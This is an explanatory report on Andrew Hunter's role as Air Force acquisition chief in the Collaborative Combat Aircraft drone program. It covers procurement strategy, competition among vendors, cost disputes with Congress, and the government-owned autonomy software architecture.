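# Andrew Hunter's role in the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft program

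## Hunter's office and the program he took over

Collaborative Combat Aircraft, or CCA, are uncrewed jets that the US Air Force is buying to fight beside its crewed fighters. People in the business often call them "loyal wingmen." Andrew Hunter was the service's acquisition chief from February 2022 to January 2025. During those years, CCA went from an idea backed by some laboratory flights to a program with contracts and a multibillion-dollar spending plan. He also took public positions on how to choose the makers, who should control the software's interfaces, and how people keep control of the aircraft. Identifying his own contribution takes some care, because an acquisition chief shares nearly every decision with others.

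### What the aircraft are for

The nonpartisan Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025) lists the jobs the Air Force has in mind for the drones: air-to-air combat, strikes on ground targets, electronic warfare, targeting and reconnaissance. A pilot in a crewed fighter gives the drone a fairly general instruction, and onboard software determines how to carry it out.

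The case for building them is mostly about aircraft numbers. Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston set it out in *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, a 2024 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper is favorable to the program, and Hunter worked at CSIS until 2021. By 2022 the Air Force fleet had shrunk to less than half its 1990 size, and roughly 80 percent of its fighters had outlived their designed service lives. A new F-35 arrives two to three years after the government pays for it, and the supply chain is sized for about 150 aircraft a year. If the United States lost many fighters in a war with China over Taiwan, the replacements could easily come too late.

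CCAs would ease that problem if they are cheaper than crewed fighters. Frank Kendall, Secretary of the Air Force in Hunter's time, put the price of a CCA at $25–30 million, against $80–110 million for a recent American F-35. That is consistent with the estimate of Air Force officials, reported by the Congressional Research Service, that a CCA would cost roughly one-third as much as a crewed fighter. They also expect savings after purchase, because operators could train largely in simulation and the aircraft would fly less.

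The Air Force calls this "affordable mass." Maj. Gen. Scott Jobe, who handled requirements at Air Combat Command, made a second argument in the U.S. Air Force's *CCA Background Briefing Transcript* (2022), that a commander can take risks with an uncrewed aircraft that would put a pilot in "not a very good position." Brig. Gen. Joseph Kunkel, a fighter pilot for thirty years, described the drone as "an extra weapons bay."

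Not everyone accepts that $25 million is affordable. CCA grew out of a research program that had aimed for $3 million an aircraft. The House of Representatives tried to restore that target, and Kendall strongly opposed it. Allen and Goldston declined to say who was right, but they worried that the Air Force would, as it usually does, keep adding expensive features. The price matters to the whole concept because a commander may be much less willing to lose a $25 million aircraft than a $3 million one.

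The planned fleet size has also changed. In 2023 an Air Force official described a notional 1,000 CCA, two for each of about 500 advanced crewed fighters. When the Air Force announced the first production contracts in June 2026, it still aimed for about 1,000 eventually and promised more than 150 by the end of the decade (U.S. Air Force, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*). Trevithick (2026) reported in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* that by September the service wanted at least 500 by 2032.

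Each CCA carries two kinds of software, and the distinction between them figures in every later argument about the program. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft in the air and gets it safely from one point to another. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) assigns it to the company that builds the airframe. Mission autonomy handles the tactical work, and a different company can write it. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen, who commands the unit that works out how to use CCA, called mission autonomy "essentially the pilot in the seat."

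*Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a February 2026 test flight that illustrates the split. An aircraft built by Anduril took off and flew itself to a set point, where mission software from another company, Shield AI, ran a series of test tasks. Anduril's own mission software then repeated them before the aircraft landed. Keeping the two layers separate, through interfaces that the government owns, lets the Air Force change tactics often without proving again that the aircraft is safe to fly.

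### Hunter and the limits of his authority

Hunter's background is in legislation, budgets and procurement. According to his Air Force biography, he worked for members and committees of the House from 1994 to 2011, the last six years on the Armed Services Committee staff. He then moved to the Pentagon as chief of staff to Ashton Carter and to Kendall, while each was under secretary for acquisition. From 2012 to 2014 he ran the Joint Rapid Acquisition Cell, which met urgent requests from troops, and from 2014 to 2021 he directed the defense-industry group at CSIS. He took office at the Air Force on 7 February 2022 and left in January 2025. He is now a senior advisor at the firm that publishes his profile, *The Honorable Andrew Hunter*.

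Hunter's formal title was assistant secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, which made him the service acquisition executive, the civilian in charge of what an armed service develops and buys. By law, an assistant secretary has whatever powers the Secretary prescribes. In his written answers before confirmation, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Mr. Andrew Hunter*, he said he would enforce the purchasing rules, manage the science and technology program and lead the acquisition workforce. He would also decide whether programs delegated to him could pass to their next stage, a role called milestone decision authority. For some programs, including the B-21 bomber, that power belonged to a higher official, the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition.

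CCA was one of more than 550 programs in Hunter's portfolio. For his first two months he also performed the duties of that under secretary, and until May 2022 he oversaw the Space Force's purchases as well.

In a September 2022 conference discussion transcribed in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Watch, Read* (2022), Hunter said that most of the authorities he needed sat at his own level, but acknowledged that he had needed the Secretary's help to create a new program executive officer, the general or senior civilian who runs a group of related programs. He added that no single office below the Secretary brings requirements and budgets together. Gen. Duke Richardson, who supplied the workforce and processes as head of Air Force Materiel Command, said on the same stage that Kendall and Hunter set the ends and he provided the ways.

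Kendall made the largest choices about CCA. He organized modernization around a list of "operational imperatives," problems the service had to solve to prevail against China, and CCA fell under the fourth. Kunkel, whose job was to find the money, told reporters in November 2022 that Kendall had given instructions to fund the aircraft so that they could enter service as soon as possible. Jobe's command worked out how far and how fast the aircraft should fly, and Maj. Gen. Heather Pringle's laboratory supplied the research. Brig. Gen. Dale White, program executive officer for fighters and advanced aircraft, dealt with the companies and prepared the program; by 2024 Brig. Gen. Jason Voorheis held that post. Hunter was not on the panel that explained this work to the press, and its four members repeatedly referred to "the Secretary."

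Below the program executive officer, a program manager runs the contracts day to day and presents the cost estimates on which the milestone decision is based. Congress controls the funding and could approve, cut or rewrite any part of the Air Force's fiscal 2025 request, which put $8.9 billion into CCA over five years, on top of $661 million planned for 2024. Hunter complained in his 2024 testimony to a Senate appropriations subcommittee, *United States Air Force Acquisition*, that the spending caps Congress enacted in 2023 had forced "difficult tradeoffs" on the service.

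This suggests that Kendall was chiefly responsible for the decision to have CCA, its pace and the acceptable price, while Congress agreed to the funding. White, Voorheis and the people under them were responsible for keeping the program on schedule. Hunter was mainly responsible for the acquisition strategy, which meant deciding how many companies to keep in the program, what kind of contract to use and what conditions to set on the software. Even there, his responsibility is hard to separate from Kendall's, because he had worked for Kendall a decade earlier and the two seldom disagreed in public.

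### What he promised the Senate

The committee asked Hunter about the F-35, the B-21, nuclear missiles and several other programs by name, but none of its questions concerned uncrewed wingmen. His answers still give a baseline for judging him because he wrote them before he had a program to defend.

Hunter wanted the Air Force to be able to upgrade its systems "in weeks and months, not years," and named changes to software buying among his highest priorities. He repeated the point that May in *We're Going to be Learning Forever*, an interview with NCMA, a contract managers' association, saying he meant to use his rapid-acquisition experience to deliver software quickly. Asked how to write achievable specifications in fast-moving fields such as artificial intelligence, he recommended open systems architecture (designs whose connections are published, so that a new supplier can replace one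 part), digital engineering and short software cycles. He also warned of "stagnation or sole source vendors" in the defense industry and wanted to bring in new firms.

Hunter wrote that the Air Force should use fixed-price development contracts only where a program's maturity and risk allow it, "which is rare." Under such a contract, a company agrees to develop something new for a set sum and bears the loss if its costs run higher.

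Most of this is what a careful nominee would say, and nearly every answer is hedged with "if confirmed." His view on contracts had more substance, and he still held it in January 2025. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force's outgoing acquisition chief on NGAS, CCA and his biggest regrets*, he argued that earlier fixed-price deals had provided some control over cost but given up control over when the equipment arrived. He had also grown wary of fixing prices far into production. He said Boeing's 2018 agreement to build ten successive batches of the T-7A training jet at set prices had looked sensible when inflation was low, but was now "probably too much risk for anyone to take." He thought speed could properly take priority over cost in some programs. He did not name CCA as one of them, and it would be an awkward fit because low cost is half the reason for building the aircraft.

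### From Skyborg to a funded program

When Hunter arrived, much of the research was already done. The best-known project was Skyborg, an Air Force Research Laboratory effort to develop software that could fly several types of uncrewed aircraft. It took over work from an earlier lab program on "attritable" aircraft, meaning ones cheap enough to lose, including Kratos's XQ-58 drone. The Air Force named Skyborg a "Vanguard," its label for priority research, in 2019 and awarded the main contracts in July 2020. In May 2021 the Air Force reported the first flight of Skyborg's central software, the autonomy core system. By late 2022 that software had flown on four different vehicles, which White took as proof that the autonomy software did not have to be tied to one airframe.

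Hunter told the Senate in May 2024 that Skyborg began with no tie to a program of record, the Pentagon's term for an effort with its own budget and an office obliged to deliver it. When the development showed promise, he said, the Air Force "essentially turned" Skyborg into one, as the foundation for CCA. He offered this as a model for moving research into the fleet.

White gave a similar account at the time but specified that the autonomy core was what moved. He called it a "direct lift" into CCA and a base on which others would build. He said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *'Wildly Successful' Skyborg Will Become Program of Record* in August 2022 that the research would continue. Hunter had said that summer that Skyborg was not meant to supply the only autonomy software, and that he was glad to see companies absorb and improve it.

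Calling Skyborg the foundation of CCA slightly overstates its role. CSIS counts it as one of six Defense Department research projects that led to CCA, and neither aircraft in the first batch was based on it. General Atomics based its design on a drone from a separate laboratory project, and Anduril got its design by buying the small company that had developed it. Skyborg gave CCA software, test experience and a good deal of confidence. Kendall and Hunter added the decision to pay for an operational aircraft.

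Hunter argued for that decision to reporters at the Pentagon in mid-2022, saying there had been "a lot of demos done, but we haven't fielded a lot of capability." DefenseScoop's *Air Force still fleshing out acquisition strategy for NGAD robotic wingmen* tied his remarks to Kendall's mandate to field new systems. A demonstration can show that a technology works, but it does not train maintenance crews or settle which squadrons will own the aircraft. Allen and Goldston make the same case at more length. They argue that very few big technological changes reach the forces except through a service program office, because only a program of record makes the service spend serious time on such questions.

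"Fielding things is more expensive than doing demos," Hunter acknowledged, and he said the cost would put pressure on the whole Air Force budget. There would probably be fewer demonstrations as a result, though he still saw a use for them where the technology was immature, as with drone swarms. CSIS's figures support his point about cost, since CCA was due to spend more in its first two years than all six earlier projects had spent in ten. It is harder to tell whether the research suffered. White and Pringle both insisted that the laboratory would go on to the next level of autonomy, but they spoke before the heavy spending began.

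Fielding was also slow. Kendall told Congress in 2024 to expect just over 100 CCA on order or delivered by September 2029. Allen and Goldston found that timeline worrying, given intelligence reports that China's leader had told his military to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. By the test Hunter set in 2022, the record was incomplete when he left because the Air Force had fielded no CCA. The first prototype flew in August 2025, seven months after his departure.

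### Timeline, February 2022 to January 2025

- **7 February 2022:** Hunter takes office and also performs the duties of the Pentagon's acquisition under secretary, until 15 April.
- **5 May 2022:** He hands the Space Force portfolio to Frank Calvelli.
- **Mid-2022:** He tells reporters that the Air Force must field CCA and has yet to settle how to buy them.
- **August 2022:** White announces that Skyborg is ready to "graduate" into a program of record.
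- **17 November 2022:** White, Jobe, Pringle and Kunkel brief the press on CCA, ahead of the fiscal 2024 budget request.
- **2023:** An Air Force official gives the notional fleet of 1,000.
- **Early 2024:** Five companies receive initial contracts to design and build CCA.
- **24 April 2024:** The Air Force picks Anduril and General Atomics to build test aircraft for the first batch, Increment 1.
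- **15 May 2024:** Hunter describes Skyborg's transition to the Senate appropriations subcommittee.
- **January 2025:** Hunter leaves office.

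## Choosing the companies that build the aircraft

Hunter's acquisition strategy centered on continuous competition. The Air Force would have suppliers compete again at each stage of the program instead of choosing one supplier for decades.

### The case against a single winner

At a George Mason University event in May 2023, Hunter said the winner of a big aircraft contest gets "a 50-year franchise that both sides are essentially locked into," according to Defense One's *USAF Sees '100 Roles' for Its Robot Wingmen*. He said every contract then becomes a "death struggle" because a company that loses may not survive until the next one.

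Once the government has a single supplier, it cannot credibly threaten to take its business elsewhere, so it has little leverage in negotiating upgrades and repairs. The supplier may also hold the data rights, meaning control over the drawings and code that another company would need to do the work. In his 2024 Senate testimony, Hunter blamed the "winner-take-all" approach for both problems, for difficulty in adding new technology, and for a shrinking defense industry.

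Continuous competition is supposed to make each contract smaller and allow companies to survive losing one. A company that loses one round can compete in the next, so the winner knows it still has rivals. Hunter expected a handful of competitors at first and 20 to 30 potential airframe builders before long, many of them new to defense work. He told the Senate that traditional methods would always have a place in Air Force purchasing.

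The best evidence for the theory comes from rocket launches. CSIS reports that United Launch Alliance, a Boeing and Lockheed Martin joint venture, was the government's only provider of medium and heavy launches from 2006 to 2016. It charged two to six times what SpaceX did and maintained that its safety record required those prices. After SpaceX began taking its business, a new chief executive promised to halve prices within two years, and the company came close to that goal and lost no rockets. Blue Origin, another launch company, failed to win a place in one phase of a military contract, kept spending its own money, and won a place in the next phase.

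The comparison with SpaceX has limits, because SpaceX had NASA as a customer before it won Air Force work, whereas a company that builds a combat drone has few buyers besides the Pentagon and allied governments. Such a company would find it hard to keep a design team together for years on the chance of another contest. Competition also requires the government to pay for more than one design and then keep parts and trained mechanics for each type it buys.

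White, the program executive officer, seems to have expected a narrower competition. He told reporters in September 2023 that the goal was "not to have multiple variants" to maintain, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He expected competition to continue for the mission systems, but thought the Air Force would eventually pick one vendor to put the whole aircraft together. Four months earlier, Hunter had predicted "many variants of CCAs" if the service got the program right. The two statements are compatible if Hunter meant the long run and White meant the first product, but they imply quite different amounts of competition among airframe makers.

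### From five companies to two

The Air Force began studying CCA concepts with industry in fiscal 2022. It tried to leave companies room to propose designs, and Lt. Gen. Richard Moore, who ran plans and programs, said the service wanted to find out what industry could do before it wrote a requirement. According to the Congressional Research Service, five companies received initial contracts in January 2024: Anduril, Boeing, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman.

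Kendall hoped to take three of them into the next stage, but he told reporters in February 2024 that the budget would support only two, according to DefenseScoop's *Anduril, General Atomics move into next phase of Air Force CCA drone*. So the number of funded competitors depended on money at least as much as on Hunter's theory. Industry may also have been reluctant. The day before the announcement, Lockheed's chief executive, Jim Taiclet, told investors that the government should pay a "risk premium" on contracts to invent new technology, because many companies had lost heavily on fixed-price development.

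On 24 April 2024 the Air Force exercised options in its contracts with Anduril and General Atomics, ordering further work that the contracts already allowed for. The options paid for detailed designs and "production representative test articles," which are aircraft close enough to the final product to test it properly. The two companies would also run the flight tests.

The Air Force planned to decide who would build the operational fleet in fiscal 2026, after this award, according to its announcement, *Air Force exercises two Collaborative Combat Aircraft option awards*. The three losing companies could still compete for that work. They would stay in a pool of more than 20 vendors, which could also compete for Increment 2, the next batch. The announcement gave no production quantities beyond the overall goal of at least 1,000 aircraft.

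In his statement that day, Hunter offered general praise for industry, calling collaboration with "both current and potential industry partners" "pivotal" and their expertise and resources "instrumental." Kendall called continuous competition "a cornerstone at every stage of this program." Hunter made that argument himself three weeks later in his Senate testimony, where he called CCA a "pathfinder" for a new way of buying.

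The losing companies could still compete for production, but "at their own expense," an Air Force spokesperson said, as reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril and General Atomics to Develop New Collaborative Combat Aircraft*. Boeing, Lockheed and Northrop would have to pay for two or more years of development, while the government covered most of the same work at Anduril and General Atomics. CSIS expected the April awards to finalize the Increment 1 design in practice, even though the production contest was formally open.

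### The fight over price ceilings

Hunter relied on competition and a simpler aircraft to keep CCA cheap. In September 2023 he said that "affordable mass" required a drone designed from the start for mass production. He said it would cost less than an F-35 and be "simpler in design," and that the Air Force would need to be disciplined about what it asked the aircraft to do. He gave no price, and White said at the same conference that there was no specific target because the service was still weighing range and payload against cost.

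Some members of Congress wanted a number. In June 2023 a House Armed Services subcommittee proposed dividing CCAs into three categories, each with a price ceiling. TWZ's *Loyal Wingman Drone Cost, Capability Concerns Emerge In Defense Bill* gives the ceilings as $3 million for "expendable" aircraft, $10 million for "attritable" ones and $25 million for "exquisite" ones. (The article credits the Senate with the idea, but CSIS and Breaking Defense both trace it to the House.)

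Kendall led the public opposition. "We're very opposed to those cost targets," he said that September, adding that he did not know where the categories had come from. He later explained that CCAs were not expendable, but that the Air Force should be able to lose a fraction of them without much effect on its operations. In November 2023 he estimated that each would cost a quarter to a third as much as an F-35, or roughly $20.5–27.5 million by TWZ's calculation. Even the highest ceiling, $25 million, would therefore have left him little room, and he later gave Congress a figure of $25–30 million.

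The final defense policy act for fiscal 2024 dropped the ceilings and required reports instead. Every six months, the Air Force and Navy would have to give Congress a table of technical milestones and a table of costs, broken down by items such as propulsion, software and spare parts. They would also have to state target and maximum figures for the price of each aircraft and the cost of flying it. The negotiators complained that neither service had "sufficiently explained" how it could afford enough aircraft.

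This was a reasonable compromise while the design was still changing, since a fixed cost ceiling might have forced cuts to range or payload before anyone knew how much of either the aircraft needed. But under a reporting rule, Congress only learns that costs are rising and would have to act again to stop the increase.

By 2024, the subcommittee's leader, Rep. Rob Wittman, had stopped worrying about affordability. He said in Breaking Defense's *Wittman* that CCAs "by their very nature" would cost much less, provided nobody added new requirements to a basic aircraft. That condition matters more than his reassurance, because an aircraft without a pilot can still be expensive. The Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone, can cost $130 million or more, mostly because of its sensors and the small number built.

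### What the program costs

The Air Force's planned spending on CCA grew quickly, from $5.8 billion for fiscal 2024–2028 in September 2023 to $8.9 billion in the following year's plan. Nearly 70 percent of the $8.9 billion fell in the plan's last two years, fiscal 2028 and 2029, so the service spent comparatively little during Hunter's years. It spent about $1.91 billion developing CCA between fiscal 2024 and the spring of 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Wants Nearly $1 Billion to Start Buying CCAs in 2027*.

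The fiscal 2027 budget request, released in April 2026, was the first to include money to buy production aircraft. Official totals differ. The Pentagon comptroller's documents list $996.5 million for procurement, $150 million in advance procurement for 2028 and $1.37 billion for research, which adds up to about $2.5 billion. The Air Force's summary, *Budget request directs $338.8 billion to DAF*, gives $2.7 billion. The press usually quotes $2.37 billion, which leaves out the advance procurement.

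The comptroller's documents do not give the number of aircraft. Military Times (2026) cited analysts who expected about 30, while Air & Space Forces Magazine calculated around 40 if the price fell below $25 million.

The Air Force has also been vague about the unit price. In March 2026, Col. Timothy Helfrich, who by then ran the fighter and advanced aircraft portfolio, said the program was "doing much better" than Kendall's goal of one-third the price of an F-35, but he gave no figure, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Officials Say They’re Beating Cost Goal for CCA Drones*. The goal's dollar value depends on which F-35 price is used, and it rises whenever the F-35 gets more expensive. The magazine used an average price of about $101 million, engine included, and got a target of up to $34 million. In June, Breaking Defense's *Air Force picks General Atomics, Anduril to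 build first CCA drone wingmen* used $82.5 million for the Air Force's version and got a target of under $30 million.

These unit prices exclude development costs. Spreading the $1.91 billion already spent over the first 150 aircraft would add almost $13 million to each, although later batches should benefit from some of that development work.

| Date | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | $5.8 billion, fiscal 2024–2028 | Air Force plan, as reported by Air & Space Forces Magazine |
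| November 2023 | $20.5–27.5 million per aircraft | Kendall's ratio, converted to dollars by TWZ |
| Spring 2024 | $557 million for fiscal 2025; $8.9 billion through fiscal 2029 | Official budget request and plan |
| Spring 2024 | $25–30 million per aircraft | Kendall's estimate to Congress |
| April 2026 | $996.5 million for procurement in fiscal 2027 | Official budget request |
| April 2026 | About 30 or 40 aircraft for that money | Outside estimates |
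| June 2026 | Under $30 million per aircraft | Inferred by Breaking Defense from Helfrich's statement |

### CSIS's praise and its doubts

In a 2024 paper for CSIS, written during Hunter's tenure, Allen and Goldston thought the Air Force had fixed two old mistakes, writing requirements too narrowly and closing competition too early. They also welcomed Anduril's selection for its effect on investors. Venture capitalists had been losing patience with the Pentagon because it praised start-ups but seldom bought much from them, and a contract potentially worth billions was more persuasive than further praise.

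Their main complaint was that nearly all the talk of saving money involved accepting a less capable or shorter-lived aircraft, and hardly anyone asked whether the industry could build the same aircraft for less. They pointed to SpaceX, which spent about $400 million developing the Falcon 9 rocket and its smaller predecessor. NASA later ran the Falcon 9's specifications through a standard government cost model and got an estimate of almost $4 billion. If Air Force estimates for drones rest on similar assumptions, $25 million might be too much even if it looks like a bargain.

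Allen told Breaking Defense that a $30 million drone ten times better than an F-35 would obviously be a good deal, but one "only a third as good" would leave the Air Force about where it started. He reserved judgment because the public knew too little about the aircraft's range and stealth. He did see one argument for quantity, because most aircraft in CSIS's war games were destroyed on the ground, where an F-35 is as vulnerable as a cheap drone.

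The closest thing to a reply came at two events in Washington in November 2024. Losey (2024) reported in *Air Force buying more drone wingmen to develop operational tactics* that Hunter said the service was already planning for manufacture and upkeep. He said it would also judge airworthiness in "a fundamentally new way" because there was no pilot on board to protect. Helfrich said the program had stayed on track by stopping at "good enough."

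That addresses the fear of expensive extras fairly well, but not the complaint about industrial efficiency, and a lower airworthiness standard itself saves money by accepting a lesser aircraft. Competition was the part of Hunter's strategy that might have addressed the efficiency complaint, by forcing companies to find cheaper ways to work. Allen saw some signs of this in Anduril's decision to build a factory with investors' money, and in Northrop's flight tests of a drone without a CCA contract for it.

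### The same two companies win again

By November 2024, Hunter was already discussing Anduril and General Atomics as the candidates for production, and he had just approved the purchase of more prototypes from both. In Defense One's *Air Force ordering more robot wingmen for its experimentation unit*, he said the choice would depend on first flights and on who could build at the necessary rate. He thought either company could succeed and that the Air Force might well end up buying from the two of them. Boeing, Lockheed and Northrop were still eligible, but he did not discuss them as contenders in that article.

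His forecast was right. In June 2026, about seventeen months after he left, the Air Force awarded production contracts to both companies, four months ahead of schedule. The winning designs were essentially the ones it had chosen in 2024, but Helfrich insisted that this was a "new source selection" and not an extension of the 2024 contracts. The service had gone back to all five original companies and judged them on schedule, cost and performance, aiming to have more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade.

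A defender of Hunter's approach can point to Anduril, which was founded in 2017 and twice beat three of the largest defense companies in the world. Anduril calls itself the first new entrant to win a fighter program since the 1970s, according to GovConWire. A defender can also point out that neither winner was promised production while it was building prototypes, so both had reason to hurry, and that General Atomics went from contract to first flight in 15 months. The Air Force now has two suppliers for the same job, which is what Hunter wanted when he complained about franchises.

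But the three losing companies probably had little chance by 2026. The Air Force wanted many aircraft within a few years, and two of the five bidders had spent the previous two years, largely at public expense, getting ready to build them. Both had passed a major design review in 2024, and Anduril had already tried out its production tooling on the prototypes. A rival would have needed a much better or cheaper aircraft to make up for its later start. Northrop came closest to keeping pace, with a drone the Air Force designated YFQ-48A, but it was being tested for later phases of the program.

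An outsider cannot tell whether the contest was close without seeing the losing bids. Competition probably mattered most before April 2024, when five companies were on roughly equal terms, and the funding probably then decided which of them could realistically win. Letting Boeing, Lockheed and Northrop return at their own expense cost the government very little and may have kept the two favorites alert, but the right to return was worth less to the three companies with each month that they fell behind.

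For Increment 1, that right has more or less ended. Helfrich said the Air Force did not intend to let the three losing companies back in, even for orders after the first three production lots. The two remaining companies still compete over how many aircraft each will build, since the Air Force can change the split from lot to lot, and this preserves some of the bargaining power Hunter wanted.

The Air Force's leverage over the two companies depends on whether either has capacity to spare. If the Air Force needs everything both factories can make to reach its goal of 500 aircraft by 2032, it can hardly punish one company by ordering less from it.

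The rush for capacity has brought Boeing, one of the losing companies, back as a supplier. Trevithick (2026), in *General Atomics FQ-42 CCA Drone Production Ramp Up To Be Boosted*, reported in October that Spirit Defense, a Boeing subsidiary, would help General Atomics increase production. Troy Meink, the current Secretary, had told Senate appropriators in June that open standards would let the service bring in separate contractors for avionics, engines and even airframes, according to Shephard Media's *USAF plans major CCA expansion with new suppliers and billions in funding*. Such work makes losing less of a threat to a company's survival, as Hunter hoped, but a company that supplies its rival puts little pressure on that rival's prices.

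Increment 2 will be a better test because no company enters it with a government-funded design already in production for the same requirement. Nine companies received early contracts in late 2025. The Air Force has not named them, and their concepts range from aircraft cheaper than the first batch to considerably more expensive ones. As many as six designs could advance, Novelly (2026) reports in *Up to six designs could move ahead in Air Force’s next robot-wingman*, and the concept phase could end by May 2027. The Air Force will then have to decide, as it did in 2024, how many competitors to fund and for how long.

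## Autonomy software and the government-owned architecture

The Air Force has kept more companies competing to write the drones' mission autonomy software than to build the aircraft. It can do this because it owns the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), a set of interfaces between the software and the aircraft that the program's vendors and aircraft makers have to use. Hunter favored this kind of arrangement from his first year in office, although he rarely discussed A-GRA itself in public and did not invent it.

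### How one company's software runs on another's jet

An interface specifies the messages that two pieces of software can send each other, including their format and meaning. According to Open Arsenal's *Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA)*, the standard's official page, the interfaces are non-proprietary, so any company can write software to fit them. Each company keeps its own algorithms, such as the code that decides which of two drones should chase a target, and the Air Force buys a license to use them. If the aircraft's manufacturer owned the interface, the result would be vendor lock, because a rival would need the manufacturer's permission, and probably its engineers, to put new software on the jet.

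Roughly speaking, the aircraft reports its position, its condition and what its sensors have found. Mission autonomy sends back instructions, such as a place to fly to or a direction to point a sensor. It does not move the control surfaces; flight autonomy carries out the instructions and keeps the aircraft within safe limits. FLYING's *Air Force Taps Merlin to Refine Aircraft Autonomy* explains that A-GRA lets the Air Force mark which parts of the software have flight certification and will stay largely unchanged. Developers can then replace the rest.

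If the Air Force wants to run Hivemind, Shield AI's mission autonomy software, on Anduril's YFQ-44A, Anduril has to make the aircraft's functions available through the standard interface, and Shield AI has to make Hivemind send and accept the same messages. Engineers then load the software onto the aircraft's computers and test it on the ground before flight. This stage still takes work, because two programs can use the same message correctly but be built on different assumptions about how tightly the jet can turn.

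The February 2026 test described earlier used this pairing. Anduril engineer Tyler Gavin told a conference covered by Aerospace America that Hivemind ran a set of test cards, or scripted tasks, and Anduril's own software then ran the same ones.

Col. John Dayton, who led the Air Force's mission systems architecture group, said that replacing a human-machine interface, the screens and controls a person uses, had once taken four months and now took under five hours. *Collaborative Combat Aircraft autonomy architecture, air vehicle being developed separately, official says* (Taylor, 2025) quotes him as adding that the standard was "proving itself out in the lab." Open Arsenal makes a much broader claim, that mission software can move between aircraft "in hours rather than months." That may be true once both sides have prepared, but Dayton's example concerned a display in a laboratory.

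### The companion architecture for mission systems

A-GRA's companion, the Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture (AMS GRA), covers mission systems, which are equipment such as sensors and radios that an aircraft needs for its job but not for flight. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force accelerates warfighter tech, releases foundational open architectures* describes AMS GRA as the framework for integrating these systems quickly across different aircraft, and A-GRA as the common baseline for developing and testing autonomy. For example, replacing a radar would mainly involve AMS GRA, and replacing the software that controls where it points would involve A-GRA.

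AMS GRA connects CCA to Next Generation Air Dominance (NGAD), the crewed fighter program that produced the F-47. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Allvin to Congress*, Gen. David Allvin, then the Air Force chief of staff, told senators that the F-47 and CCA share a mission systems architecture, so advances in one will help the other. Hunter had already said that much of CCA's approach to mission systems came from NGAD.

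### What Hunter said about software

In mid-2022, a reporter asked Hunter whether one prime contractor would develop a single drone model. He said the strategy was undecided but he was not inclined to choose "one company that does everything," according to DefenseScoop. He called autonomy "a tough nut to crack" and welcomed anyone willing to spend money on it, "provided that they're working for us." He did not explain how the Air Force would ensure that, but a government-owned interface is one way, because it lets a company invest in its own software without gaining control of the aircraft.

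Hunter told a House subcommittee in March 2023 that the Air Force was controlling NGAD's costs through continuous competition, including for software, and by "mandating the use of the government-owned reference architecture." About CCA he said only that it would build on the service's extensive existing work on autonomy. The House Armed Services Committee printed his testimony in *Fiscal Year 2024 Budget Request of the Department of Defense* (2024).

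A month later, Sen. Tom Cotton asked whether the Air Force was coordinating how crewed aircraft would control the drones. Hunter replied that analysts had done a lot of work on this but that the service still had to demonstrate "how it actually will work" (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2023). He expected to learn from an Australian drone that was already flying. *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reports that in October 2026, three and a half years after Cotton's question, the Air Force showed that an F-22 in flight could direct a YFQ-44A.

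Hunter's 2024 testimony contains little about software. His joint statement with Lt. Gen. Richard Moore that April covered CCA's prototypes and funding but not its autonomy (Hunter and Moore (2024), in *Air Force, Fixed-Wing Tactical and Training Aircraft Programs*). On 8 May he called CCA "the exemplar" of fast, affordable development, but neither "autonomy" nor "architecture" appears in the word index to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Air Force Modernization* (2024).

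Hunter was more specific a week later, when he told Senate appropriators in writing that CCA had "leveraged the existence" of AMS GRA and A-GRA, along with earlier prototypes and the Air Force's Agile Development Office. By his account, the architectures came before the program's acquisition strategy, and his part was to build that strategy around them. The public record does not show how much of that choice was his and how much was Kendall's or the program office's.

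In July 2024, during Hunter's tenure, the Air Force chose five companies to work on CCA's autonomy (Albon, 2024, *Air Force picks five firms to build autonomy package for drone wingmen*). They were a separate group from the two companies building the aircraft, so the selection put the split between airframe and software into practice.

In his January 2025 exit interview with Breaking Defense, Hunter made a new argument for the architectures. Besides preventing vendor lock, he said, they have "a business purpose," which is to give the government a more direct relationship with the companies that make mission systems. In a traditional program, the prime contractor chooses and negotiates with the radar supplier, so officials may know the total price but little about what the supplier does with its share. Hunter wanted the government to see "where the money's going" and how fast the technology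 was advancing. He was talking about mission systems, so the argument applies most directly to AMS GRA, but it also applies to software.

### The case for a single integrator

White did not expect the separation to last. In September 2023 he predicted that one vendor would eventually put the whole aircraft together, including the mission systems and the autonomy software, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He also ruled out making the government the system integrator, the party responsible for getting all the parts to work together.

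There are good reasons to have one company design both the jet and its mission autonomy. That company can fit the tactics to the exact engine and sensors, and can change both sides of the interface between the jet and the software at once. A common standard has to suit several aircraft, so it may leave out information that would help on one of them. It is also slower to change, because every vendor has to adapt.

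Assigning responsibility for failures is a harder problem. If a drone turns late and loses its target, the software company can blame the aircraft's sensor data and the aircraft maker can blame the software. The Air Force can hold a single integrator accountable, but with separate contracts, government engineers may have to work out who was at fault, which brings back some of the integrator's job that White wanted to avoid.

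Test experience partly supports this view. Maj. Trent McMullen, whose team at Eglin Air Force Base flies autonomy software on XQ-58 drones, told the conference covered by Aerospace America that creating AI agents had been easier than integrating them with older hardware, data links and requirements written without autonomy in mind. A-GRA may reduce that difficulty on new aircraft that use it from the start, but it cannot remove all of it.

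The main counterargument is that airframes and software age at different rates. The Air Force may keep a jet for decades, while the best mission software could change within a year. The company that builds the best jet also will not necessarily write the best code. With a shared interface, companies can still offer integrated products. Anduril, for example, can offer its own software on its own aircraft, but it has to show that this software performs better there than Hivemind does.

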